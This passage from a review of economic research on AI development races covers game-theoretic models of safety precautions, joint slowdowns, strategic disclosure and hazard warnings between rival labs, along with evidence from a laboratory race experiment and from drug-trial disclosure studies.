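Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits AI agents, since a company that is behind can still do harm by testing or releasing an unsafe one. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With no information and e = 0.9, each state chooses 55% of the safety level it would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless that level was capped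 at 1. In their simulations, splitting the contribution to safety also raised the risk of disaster with private and public information.

Some of Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases fit their theory better than others. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race. However, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had discovered its mistake. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 fits better. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a high priority for the American satellite programme, but he changed course after the Soviet launch, and an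 American satellite followed four months later. The researchers picked these cases to match the theory's predictions, so the cases illustrate the theory but don't test it.

Disclosure may also affect a race by making it more decisive, as the history of the atomic bomb suggests. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States greatly increased its spending on the bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, because governments could now see how effort would turn into progress. Proof that a training method reliably improves agents could likewise make the race more decisive, and so usually more dangerous, even if no developer's relative position changed.

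### Slowing down together

Real companies can respond to each other's restraint, unlike developers in a model where the race ends with a single winner. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour slowing down if their competitors did the same. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to. In its model, each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The highest capability society can handle safely, called the safety threshold, rises at a fixed speed g that is less than 1. If the leading firm's capability passes this threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits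 grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

The firms can pace themselves by moving along the threshold at speed g. If both race instead, each adds an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the danger, measured as a constant rate of disaster, is below this amount, the firms prefer racing and can't sustain a slowdown. When it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows down, so endless racing isn't stable. Between these limits, the firms can end up either pacing or racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

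This result assumes that firms can see each other's capabilities immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also considered what happens if a model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time, L, before release. A firm that breaks the slowdown can then race unnoticed and build a lead of L(1 − g). If full speed is one month of progress per month and the slowed pace, g, is 0.5, a six-month delay gives the cheater a three-month lead. The cheater keeps that lead even if its rival then starts to race.

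Whether the slowdown holds depends on how long a firm takes to notice that its rival is cheating. In the same example, with a danger of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm, measured against its starting rate of profit. Cheating is worth less than pacing if the rival notices at once (0.345) or after 0.3 units of time (0.382). At a delay of one unit, cheating is worth 0.410 and the slowdown collapses. The firms can sustain the slowdown for any delay up to about 0.61 units. These units are abstract, so the calculation doesn't show how many months would be too long for real companies.

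The delay matters only at intermediate levels of danger. If the danger is very low, firms race no matter how quickly they learn about each other. If it is high enough, they can sustain a slowdown at any delay. Joint racing can also still occur in the version with a delay, so faster disclosure makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Rivals would only need to know how capable the unreleased model is, so the evaluator could support a slowdown without revealing how the company built it, provided that rivals trust its report.

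### Learning that a rival has stopped

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms whose only decision is when to stop for good. Until they stop, both advance at the same speed. The leader's progress creates a danger for both firms, which ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they don't race forever, as long as the danger eventually outweighs the profit from going further.

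Slow news can undo this. A firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to danger until its rival notices and stops too. If the news takes too long on average, one possible outcome is that neither firm ever stops and disaster becomes certain. The slowest rate of news that rules this out, in the version with constant danger, is:

minimum rate = rα / (λ − α + β)

Here r is the discount rate, λ is the rate of disaster while the firms race, and α and β are defined as before. With r = 0.1, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.25, the minimum rate is 1/15, so news must arrive within 15 units of time on average. That requirement is weak, since racing would lead to disaster after one unit on average. The firms are patient and lose everything in a disaster, so they value even a small chance of a joint stop highly. With faster news, the firms stop sooner, but each still hopes that the other will stop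 first.

Faster news can also do harm if firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh added the possibility that a rival will never stop racing. Two firms that are willing to stop might do so together on an agreed date. But if each can quickly check whether the other has stopped, both may keep racing until they have proof, and the joint stop fails. When news is faster still, stopping first becomes attractive again because the rival will soon see it and follow.

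In the paper's example, this problem appears when each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to stop. The joint stop breaks down when the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, but a firm becomes willing to stop first only when the delay is below about 0.56, so neither kind of stop happens between those values. If the firms put that chance above roughly 12%, faster news never produces this gap. The harm therefore arises here only when the firms trust each other very little, although the percentages would change with other parameter values.

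A benchmark score also doesn't show whether a developer has stopped. When METR publishes the time horizon of a released model, rivals learn what the developer could do some time ago, but not whether it is still training a stronger model. A long gap between releases doesn't show this either, since it might mean a pause, a technical problem or a large project in progress.

Economists disagree about whether greater danger makes restraint more likely. It does in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models. Tan reached the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the prospect of a more harmful catastrophe makes firms race in more situations, even when they expect to lose by racing. In Tan's model, a catastrophe hurts both firms whichever of them deploys the AI, so the danger cancels out when a firm decides whether to move first. The answer depends on whether one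 firm's restraint can lower the shared risk. A firm has much more reason to hold back if its rival will see it and do the same than if the rival will deploy anyway.

### How well the models fit agent development

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build leading agents, and other companies compete with them, so two-firm models leave out much of the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two teams to five with e = 1 and µ = 4 raises the risk from 8% to 33% with private information and from 23% to 45% with public information. But at µ = 10, the same change cuts the risk with private information from 1.3% to 0.5%, because at least one of the five teams is likely to be strong enough to win safely.

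In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) studied the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They found that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on this work, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the pool from safety towards speed. A slowdown is probably also harder to sustain with many firms, since each has to watch several others and any of them could break it.

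Developers also release new agents every few months, and a company that loses one round can win the next. Fudenberg and Koh's model of changing speeds fits this pattern much better than a model of a single race for a final prize. Repeated releases should also reduce enmity in the narrow sense used here, because a company loses some sales when a rival succeeds but stays in business. But if agents speed up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing, one round could settle the whole race, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

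Nobody has measured decisiveness for agents, but it may be high. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and developers have improved agents with the familiar method of using larger models and more reinforcement learning. Luck probably plays a larger role in finding the next method. Public scores may therefore be more dangerous among companies scaling up a known method than among those exploring new ones.

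*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that an unreleased model earns no profit and creates no danger. That assumption fits real companies poorly. They already use their agents internally to write software and run experiments, which could help a cheater pull further ahead before anyone notices. This would make a slowdown harder to sustain than Fudenberg and Koh calculated. But an agent could also cause serious harm inside the company that built it, and that danger before release would discourage cheating.

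These race models also assume that public information is far more precise than what a benchmark provides. The leader's safety level, D/e, depends on the exact size of its lead, but time horizons rank AI models more reliably than they measure the distance between them. If a score made a developer with a large lead look evenly matched with its rival, that developer could drop precautions needlessly.

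None of the models that compare states of knowledge lets a firm raise its budget after bad news. Emery-Xu and colleagues justify this by arguing that such races are too short for states to expand their budgets much, but AI companies can raise money and buy computing power between releases. In *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, firms choose how much to invest when the winner takes most of the market. The paper finds that competition leads them to commit more capital than the benefit to society justifies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but can make a disaster after it arrives more or less likely, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level.

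Finally, the models separate news about a capability from the ability to copy it, but a detailed disclosure can provide both. In the earlier example of a leader with a capability of 0.8, if the rival is at 0.2 and e = 1, publishing both scores would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.6. If the publication also contains enough know-how to lift the rival to 0.4, the lead shrinks to 0.4 and the leader's safety level returns to 0.4. If the rival reaches 0.6, the leader's safety level drops to 0.2. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, likewise found that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are similar. But they also found that firms have a reason to wait, because a company that lets its rivals go first can learn from their experiments without running the risks itself.

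## Models of choosing what to reveal: deterring or provoking a rival

Race models usually take what each firm knows as given, but real companies largely choose what to announce and when. Economists have studied this choice mainly in patent races. Firms have a reason to announce progress that would deter rivals and to hide progress that would provoke them into investing more. Outsiders who study only published announcements may therefore overestimate how often news of progress deters rivals and underestimate how often it provokes them.

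### How the rival's position decides its reaction

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs in a row to win a patent. Each firm chooses its research effort. More effort raises the chance of a breakthrough at any moment, but the cost rises with the square of the effort. A firm can prove that it has made the first breakthrough without revealing how, for instance by publishing a video of a working prototype.

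When both firms can see each other's progress, one firm's success discourages a rival that is still at the start and spurs a rival that has already had a breakthrough. With a patent worth 1, a cost parameter of 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, Kocourek's equations give each firm an effort of 0.35 at the start. After one firm's breakthrough, its rival cuts its effort to 0.25, because it would now need two breakthroughs before the leader makes one. If the rival catches up, both firms raise their effort to 0.70, since the next breakthrough wins the patent.

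When progress is private, a firm has to guess how far along its rival is when deciding whether to announce a breakthrough. Kocourek measured the difficulty of research as the cost parameter times the discount rate, divided by the value of the patent. When difficulty is below about 0.11, firms never announce a breakthrough, because the rival will probably have one soon and the news would then make it work harder. Above about 0.17, they announce at once, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. Between those values, each firm tends to wait, hoping the other will announce first. Once one firm has announced, the other always keeps its own breakthrough secret.

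If rivals can match a new agent within months, agent development resembles the easy research in which firms in the model keep their progress secret. But AI companies constantly announce progress, so they probably expect benefits that the model omits, such as attracting customers and capital.

News of a breakthrough can also change whether a rival thinks the project is possible. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes two recent papers on this. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research. In the model of Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), disclosing a milestone encourages a rival by showing that the project is feasible, but also discourages it by showing that the leader is further ahead. Firms disclose the milestone when the discouragement is stronger.

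Which effect is stronger may depend on timing. In the model of *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995), firms that are unsure whether the project is feasible announce an early success but suppress a late one. A likely reason is that rivals are still hopeful early in the race, so they mainly learn from the news that they are behind. Later, after failing for a long time, a rival may be close to quitting, and news of a success would restore its confidence in the project.

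### When the news helps the rival catch up

Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, modelled a disclosure that carries know-how as well as news of progress. A leader has an intermediate result of some quality between 0 and 1 and may publish it. The follower then obtains its own result and decides whether to pay a development cost, c. If both firms develop a product, competition reduces each one's revenue to a fraction α of what it would otherwise be. A follower that expects the leader to continue should do so itself only if its own result is at least:

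minimum result = 2c/α − 1

With c = 0.45 and α = 0.6, for example, the minimum is 0.5. The follower would always continue if it expected the leader to drop out, so a leader gains by showing that it is committed. But publication also lets the follower make up part of the gap between the two results. If the follower's own result is 0.3 and it makes up half the gap, it improves to 0.45 and quits when the leader publishes a result of 0.6, whereas it improves to 0.6 and stays in the race when the leader publishes a result of 0.9.

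This is why, when competition is weak and development costs are moderate, Gill's leader publishes promising results but keeps very good ones secret unless publishing them would leak little know-how. When costs are low and competition is not too strong, no announcement would make the follower quit, so the leader stays silent. When costs are high, publication always deters the follower. When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the follower already assumes that the leader will continue, so the leader gains nothing by publishing.

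Gill also cites evidence that firms often announce products early. Of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% reached the market at least six months after the announcement. Competitors complained that Microsoft sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. Such an announcement can deter a rival only if the rival believes it.

A firm may disclose information that helps its rivals because it needs to persuade someone else. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models firms that can show their worth only through signals that also give competitors useful information, so disclosure helps rivals rather than deterring them. In a 1980 version, the firm is selling new shares to pay for its project. It discloses as long as it gains more from investors than it loses to competitors. Anthropic faced a similar choice when it described accelerating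 AI research in the filing for its share offering.

Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very large rewards for winning can lead firms to hide their breakthroughs, which slows overall innovation. AI companies that expect the winner to take most of the market may therefore share less know-how while still advertising their results.

### What published failures do

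Rivals also learn from each other's failures. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2025) models firms considering the same project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. Each firm runs its own tests, which can show that the project is bad but can never prove that it is good. The first firm to invest in a good project takes all the revenue.

A firm that hears of a rival's failure gives up. If it hears nothing, its rivals may have found no problem, or they may have found one and quietly quit. A firm that turns out to be the first to invest therefore has reason to worry that the others found a problem. Economists call this the winner's curse. If firms usually publish their failures, silence suggests that rivals have found no problem, so firms invest sooner.

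For example, suppose two firms are considering a project that has even odds of being good. Investing costs 0.7 and could bring in revenue of 1, and tests expose a bad project at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. The earliest a firm invests is at time 1.06 if the firms hide every failure, and at 0.53 if they publish every failure. The chance that at least one firm invests in a bad project is 43% either way, because competition makes the firms use the extra information to invest earlier. By the same logic, regular reports on agents' weaknesses could encourage investment whenever a new report contains no bad news.

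Bobtcheff and colleagues also let firms choose how much to disclose. A firm that discloses less than its rival has an advantage because it learns more than it reveals. If a government pays firms to publish failures, a moderate payment works best in the model because it often leads only one firm to disclose. The other firm is then better informed and can wait for more evidence. A very large payment makes both firms disclose, and competition eliminates the benefit.

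### A safety warning that is also news of progress

Ding's own model concerns a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its AI. The laboratory can warn people who can protect against the danger, such as the makers of vulnerable software, but a rival will hear the warning too. Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview prompted Ding's analysis.

The laboratory privately knows whether its tests have found a hazard and whether its research has reached an advanced stage. In Ding's numerical example, which uses invented values, the tests find a hazard 20% of the time. A laboratory that has found a hazard has a 70% chance of being at the advanced stage, compared with 10% for one that has not. A warning proves that the hazard exists but does not directly show which stage the research has reached.

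After seeing whether the laboratory has issued a warning, the rival either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for instance by bringing forward a training run. Accelerating is worth v_H to the rival if the laboratory is advanced and v_L if it is not. It costs c, plus an extra h if the hazard is real, since rushing is then more dangerous. The rival should accelerate after a warning only if it believes that the laboratory is advanced with a probability of at least:

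u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

The example sets v_H at 10, v_L at 0, and both c and h at 3, so the threshold u is 0.6. Without any news, the rival would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its plan. If it learned of a randomly chosen hazard, it would think the laboratory 70% likely to be advanced, so it would accelerate. If the hazard were frightening enough to raise h to 5, the threshold would be 0.8 and no warning would lead the rival to accelerate.

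The result also requires that the rival can still catch up. If nobody could catch an advanced laboratory, a rival would gain less from accelerating against it than against a weaker one, and news of progress would deter the rival.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent, and why pursuit is uncertain

A laboratory that issues a warning receives a return, b, which combines its own benefit from better protection with any outside reward. It also pays a reporting cost, k, for work such as checking the finding and removing details that attackers could use. In the example, this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. If the rival accelerates, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, while a less advanced one loses only 1. If x is the probability that a warning makes the rival accelerate, a laboratory issues the warning when:

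- k ≤ b − 3x, if it is advanced
- k ≤ b − x, if it is less advanced

Suppose b is 4 and the rival never reacts. Both kinds of laboratory then issue warnings equally often, so 70% of warnings come from advanced ones. This is above the 60% threshold, so the rival would want to accelerate after every warning. But if it always did, advanced laboratories would issue warnings only when the cost was below 1, while the others would do so whenever it was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would no longer want to accelerate.

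In the only stable outcome, the rival accelerates after 60.61% of warnings. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so the rival is indifferent between its two options. Advanced laboratories report 18% of the hazards they find, and less advanced ones report 28%. If the reporting cost is 3, a less advanced laboratory issues a warning and an advanced one stays silent, even if they have identical evidence.

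Ding also examined rivals that differ in how costly acceleration is for them, perhaps because some have spare chips. Those with low costs accelerate and the others keep to their plans. Their managers don't need to choose at random, but someone who doesn't know a rival's costs can predict its reaction only as a probability.

### How a reporting subsidy can backfire

A warning about a real hazard lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points in the example, because people take precautions. If the rival accelerates, the chance rises by 4 points. The overall change, in percentage points, is therefore:

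change in accident risk = probability of a warning × (4x − 3)

The laboratory's own benefit from better protection is 0.75, and a subsidy adds to it. The table shows the outcomes Ding's formulas give for five subsidies, each compared with the outcome when laboratories cannot issue warnings.

| Subsidy | Total return (b) | Probability of a warning | Probability that a warning triggers pursuit (x) | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
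|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.8% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 2.6% | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 4.2% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 5.3% | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 7.7% | 100% | +0.077 |

A small subsidy lowers risk because it produces more warnings while the rival still seldom reacts. But a larger subsidy also makes advanced laboratories more willing to issue warnings. This gives the rival more reason to accelerate, and it does so more often until the extra pursuit offsets the laboratories' added willingness to warn. Each warning therefore does less good as the subsidy grows. Past a subsidy of 1.725, this loss outweighs the benefit of more warnings, and past 4.2 the average warning does more harm than good.

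A regulator could easily miss the change, because exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories for any subsidy up to 5.85. The published warnings therefore look the same while pursuit becomes much more common. Ding suggests comparing these warnings with confidential records of every hazard laboratories find, which would show what the laboratories had withheld.

A subsidy helps only if the laboratory has so little to lose from an accident that it would otherwise issue too few warnings. In the example, the laboratory loses 25 if an accident happens. If it lost 140 instead and the other basic values stayed the same, the best subsidy would be zero.

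### Why unsubsidised warnings reduce risk in the model

If a laboratory issues a warning without an outside reward, that is evidence that the warning makes an accident less likely. The laboratory pays to report the hazard and may lose part of its lead, and it gains only a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it. It would not accept these losses if it expected pursuit to add more danger than the precautions removed. In the example, the precautions are worth 0.75 to the laboratory, and the added danger from pursuit lowers its payoff by only about 0.11 on average.

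This guarantee no longer holds if the laboratory receives an outside reward for issuing warnings, because it might then issue one that it expects to raise the risk. Publicity is such a reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a company that issues warnings partly to impress customers. Warnings may still reduce risk despite the reward. In the example, they do so until the reward reaches 4.2, or 5.6 times the laboratory's own benefit, but this limit depends on the values used.

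The guarantee also fails if a warning protects the laboratory's own users while the rival's acceleration endangers other people, because the laboratory ignores the harm to those people. It would also fail if the laboratory badly underestimated its rival's reaction.

Unsubsidised laboratories may also issue no warnings at all. If the rival would treat any warning as a sure sign of advanced progress and always accelerate, even a less advanced laboratory that issued one would lose 1 from pursuit and gain only 0.75. Ding sets this outcome aside because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from warning, so the rival should assume that an unexpected warning came from one of them. Real companies may not reason this carefully, and a small subsidy could then be needed to get any warnings.

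### Adding a confidential channel

A laboratory could instead report a hazard privately to people who can protect against it. Ding supposes that a confidential report reaches fewer of them than a public warning and lowers accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. With the subsidy at 3.25, the laboratory's return is 4 from a public warning and 3.75 from a confidential report.

An advanced laboratory thus gives up only 0.25 by reporting confidentially, and it avoids an expected loss of 3x from pursuit. It is indifferent between the two channels when 3x = 0.25, or x = 8.33%. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. If the rival accelerated less often, they would all report publicly, and it would want to accelerate every time.

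Adding the confidential channel therefore cuts pursuit after a public warning from 60.61% to 8.33%. Laboratories also report more of their hazards, because pursuit is now less likely and advanced laboratories can avoid it entirely. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. The confidential channel alone would reduce risk by less, 0.125 points, because its reports reach fewer people.

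Compulsory publication does worse. If laboratories had to publish every hazard, 70% of the warnings would come from advanced laboratories, and the rival would always accelerate. With Ding's values, accident risk would then rise by 0.2 points.

These results depend on the rival never learning of the confidential reports. They also seem to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's advice that firms should commit to showing each other their internal progress. Openness looks better when firms are trying to slow down together, as theirs are, because they can hold each other to the slowdown. Ding's firms are simply competing, and the rival makes a single decision with no agreement to protect, so secrecy looks better there.

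### What test scores would change

In Ding's model, the rival can only infer the laboratory's progress from the hazard. Real announcements usually report performance directly. Anthropic, for example, published a summary of benchmark results with its April warning.

Suppose b is 4, there is no confidential channel, and every warning includes a score that reveals the laboratory's stage of research. The rival would always accelerate against an advanced laboratory and never against a less advanced one. Advanced laboratories would report only 8% of their hazards, down from 18% without scores, while less advanced ones would report 33%. About 37% of warnings would trigger pursuit. Accident risk would fall by 0.048 points, twice as much as without scores, despite the drop in reporting by advanced laboratories.

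Unlike the advanced laboratories in this calculation, leading AI companies regularly publish high scores. They probably gain more from customers and investors than they expect to lose to rivals, much like the firms Bhattacharya and Ritter described. If a company has already published its scores, a later safety warning gives rivals less new information about its progress, so they would react mainly to the scores.

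## Experiments on people and natural experiments in drug development

Models of disclosure predict that news of a rival's progress can make a company speed up or slow down, depending on their relative positions. Researchers have tested this in a laboratory game about an AI race and, far more often, in drug development, where public records show what companies disclosed and which projects their rivals then started or stopped.

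### A laboratory race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

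Unsafe moves put a player's earnings at risk only if the player won or tied. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, so choosing it half the time halved the risk.

These rules give each player an incentive to take slightly more risk than the other. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single Unsafe move, that player wins outright with a risk of only 10% and can expect to earn about 99 units. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues creates the same incentive, since the smallest advantage decides the winner.

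Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose it about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not. In a third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

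They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average race position, the coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time.

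The effect looks weaker in the model the researchers registered in advance, which allows each pair to have its own general tendency towards Unsafe play. The coefficient there, 0.282, fell just short of statistical significance. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between cautious and reckless pairs. Each choice also depended on everything earlier in the game, so neither estimate isolates the effect of one move on the next.

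The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%, but the result was barely significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Every player always saw the opponent's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the experiment did not test disclosure. Many players matched unsafe behaviour despite this complete transparency, although Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that more transparency could reduce the pressure to do so. The closest earlier experiment they cite is Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), a repeated patent race in which the technology was uncertain. A test of disclosure would let players in some randomly chosen pairs see each other's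 progress, while players in the other pairs would see only their own. The race models make the same comparison between public and private information.

The game also measured caution rather than investment. Players could not raise money, hire staff or switch projects, and they were members of the public playing for a few pounds. Researchers looking for evidence on investment have turned to companies with far more at stake.

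### Why drug trials are useful evidence

A new drug normally passes through three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 tests its safety in a small group, Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether it works, and Phase 3 is meant to confirm the result in a larger group. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. Registries and commercial databases record when companies start, finish and abandon each trial, so researchers can observe investment in individual projects, information that AI companies almost never reveal.

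The records also show which rivals treat the same disease, and so compete for the same patients, and which use similar technology, in that their drugs act on the body through the same mechanism. A company should welcome the failure of a drug that would have taken its patients, but worry about the failure of a drug that works the same way as its own.

### News of a rival's success

Zhang (2023), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors’ Voluntary Disclosures*, treated the start of an early-phase trial as a sign of interim success and examined how other companies in the same therapeutic area responded. Companies invested less after a strong rival disclosed that it had started a trial, and more after a weak rival did. This matches the theory that companies give up when they are far behind and compete harder when they can catch the leader. A weak company's progress may also be better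 evidence of feasibility, because if a company with few resources succeeded, others probably can too.

The main threat to this result is that the companies chose what to announce. A strong company has more reason to make an announcement if it expects to deter rivals by doing so, so the published announcements may overstate how often good news deters rivals. Strong companies might also enter an area just as others were already planning to leave.

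Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, distinguished between the two kinds of rival. They measured how a company's chance of starting a Phase 2 trial in a given month changes with the number of Phase 2 successes and failures other companies have reported. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in that number.

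| Rivals' drugs | More successes | More failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | +1.65 | −1.17 |
| Same therapeutic class | −1.08 | +1.86 |

Success therefore encouraged companies with similar technology and discouraged companies that hoped to treat the same patients, although the figure of −1.08 is only weakly significant. The effects are very large compared with the average monthly chance of about 1%, but a standard deviation here describes results that built up over years across a group of drugs. A single announcement would probably matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues controlled for fixed differences between drugs and for industry-wide conditions in each month, but they could not rule out that a scientific discovery in one field produced both the successes and the new trials.

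### News of a rival's failure

*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) followed 10,639 Phase 2 projects between 1997 and 2014 to test whether companies were more likely to abandon a project in the two quarters after a rival abandoned a related one. The comparison group was projects for the same disease that had been in Phase 2 for the same time, but without such recent news.

| Relation to the rival's failed project | Change in the rate of abandonment |
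|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Companies abandoned an average of 1.2% of projects each quarter, so even a doubling leaves the rate at about 2.5%. The great majority of companies carried on after their closest rival failed. Losing a competitor encouraged companies to continue only when few others were developing drugs for the same disease. Companies with projects in Phase 3 did not react to rivals' Phase 2 failures, presumably because they already had better evidence of their own.

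In 2018, for example, Incyte announced that its new type of cancer drug had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug and openly cited Incyte's failure as a reason, which companies seldom do. Bristol-Myers also closed three trials of its own version, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

The main threat to Krieger's result is that two similar drugs can also fail independently for the same biological reason. Companies were no more likely than usual to abandon projects in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, and they reacted to their closest rivals mostly in the six months after it. That timing suggests that the news itself mattered, though it doesn't rule out that similar trials happened to finish together. Krieger estimated that without learning from competitors, companies would have done 3.7% more Phase 2 activity, and that this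 learning redirected more than $2 billion of spending.

### The 2007 reporting law

Until 2007, a company usually knew that a rival's project existed and whether it had ended, but often not why it had ended. A US law passed that year required companies to publish the detailed designs and results of many trials beyond Phase 1. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined how often companies suspended projects before and after the change, using yearly records of 6,537 projects from 2002 to 2012.

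The chance that a company suspended a project in a given year was 4.7 percentage points higher after the law, adjusted for differences between projects and companies. The average chance over the whole period was 11%. But the financial crisis began soon after the law passed, and suspensions were already rising between 2004 and 2006.

Hsu and colleagues therefore also compared diseases. Medical journals had begun in 2004 to require researchers to register trials before publishing them, so academics, who have strong reasons to publish, already had a strong reason to register. The researchers expected the law to reveal more new information about diseases studied mostly by companies than about those studied mostly by academics. Suspensions did rise more for the former, and the estimate implies that the rise was 2.7 percentage points larger for a disease with only company trials than for one with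 only academic trials. For a more typical difference in the share of company trials, the gap was about half a percentage point, and companies started about 6.5% fewer new projects for the disease with the larger share.

Their explanation is that companies learned from each other's failures. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project after rivals working on the same disease had suspended theirs, as one would expect if it welcomed having fewer competitors. After the law, this pattern weakened or reversed. Companies with a poor recent record reacted most, mainly to failures by more successful companies. Companies that struggled to raise money were also more likely to suspend projects. Rivals' successes had no clear overall effect.

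Evidence from Cunningham and colleagues casts doubt on this explanation. They report that regulators barely enforced the 2007 law and that it exempted drugs that never won approval, which would include most of the failures companies were supposedly learning from. They also found that, even between 2010 and 2016, only about 20% of trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors had published results within two years of finishing. If academic results were that scarce, diseases studied mainly by academics make a poor comparison group. The rise in suspensions may be real, but its cause is unclear.

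Patients are not necessarily worse off when companies pursue fewer projects. In diseases where companies dominate drug development, Hsu and colleagues found that investment followed promising opportunities more closely after the law, and that newer drugs led to fewer reports of serious side effects. Companies may have dropped many projects that would have failed anyway.

### Waiting for results that rivals must publish

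In 2017, a new federal rule closed the exemption. Companies now had to publish results whether or not the drug won approval, normally within a year of finishing the trial. A company planning a trial could therefore expect to learn more from its rivals if it waited. Cunningham and colleagues compared trials before and after the rule:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful Phase 2 trials with results published within two years | 85% | 92% |
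| Unsuccessful Phase 2 trials with results published within two years | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Almost 70% | Below 50% |
| Active sites, such as hospitals, two years into a Phase 2 cancer trial | About 8 | Fewer than 4 |

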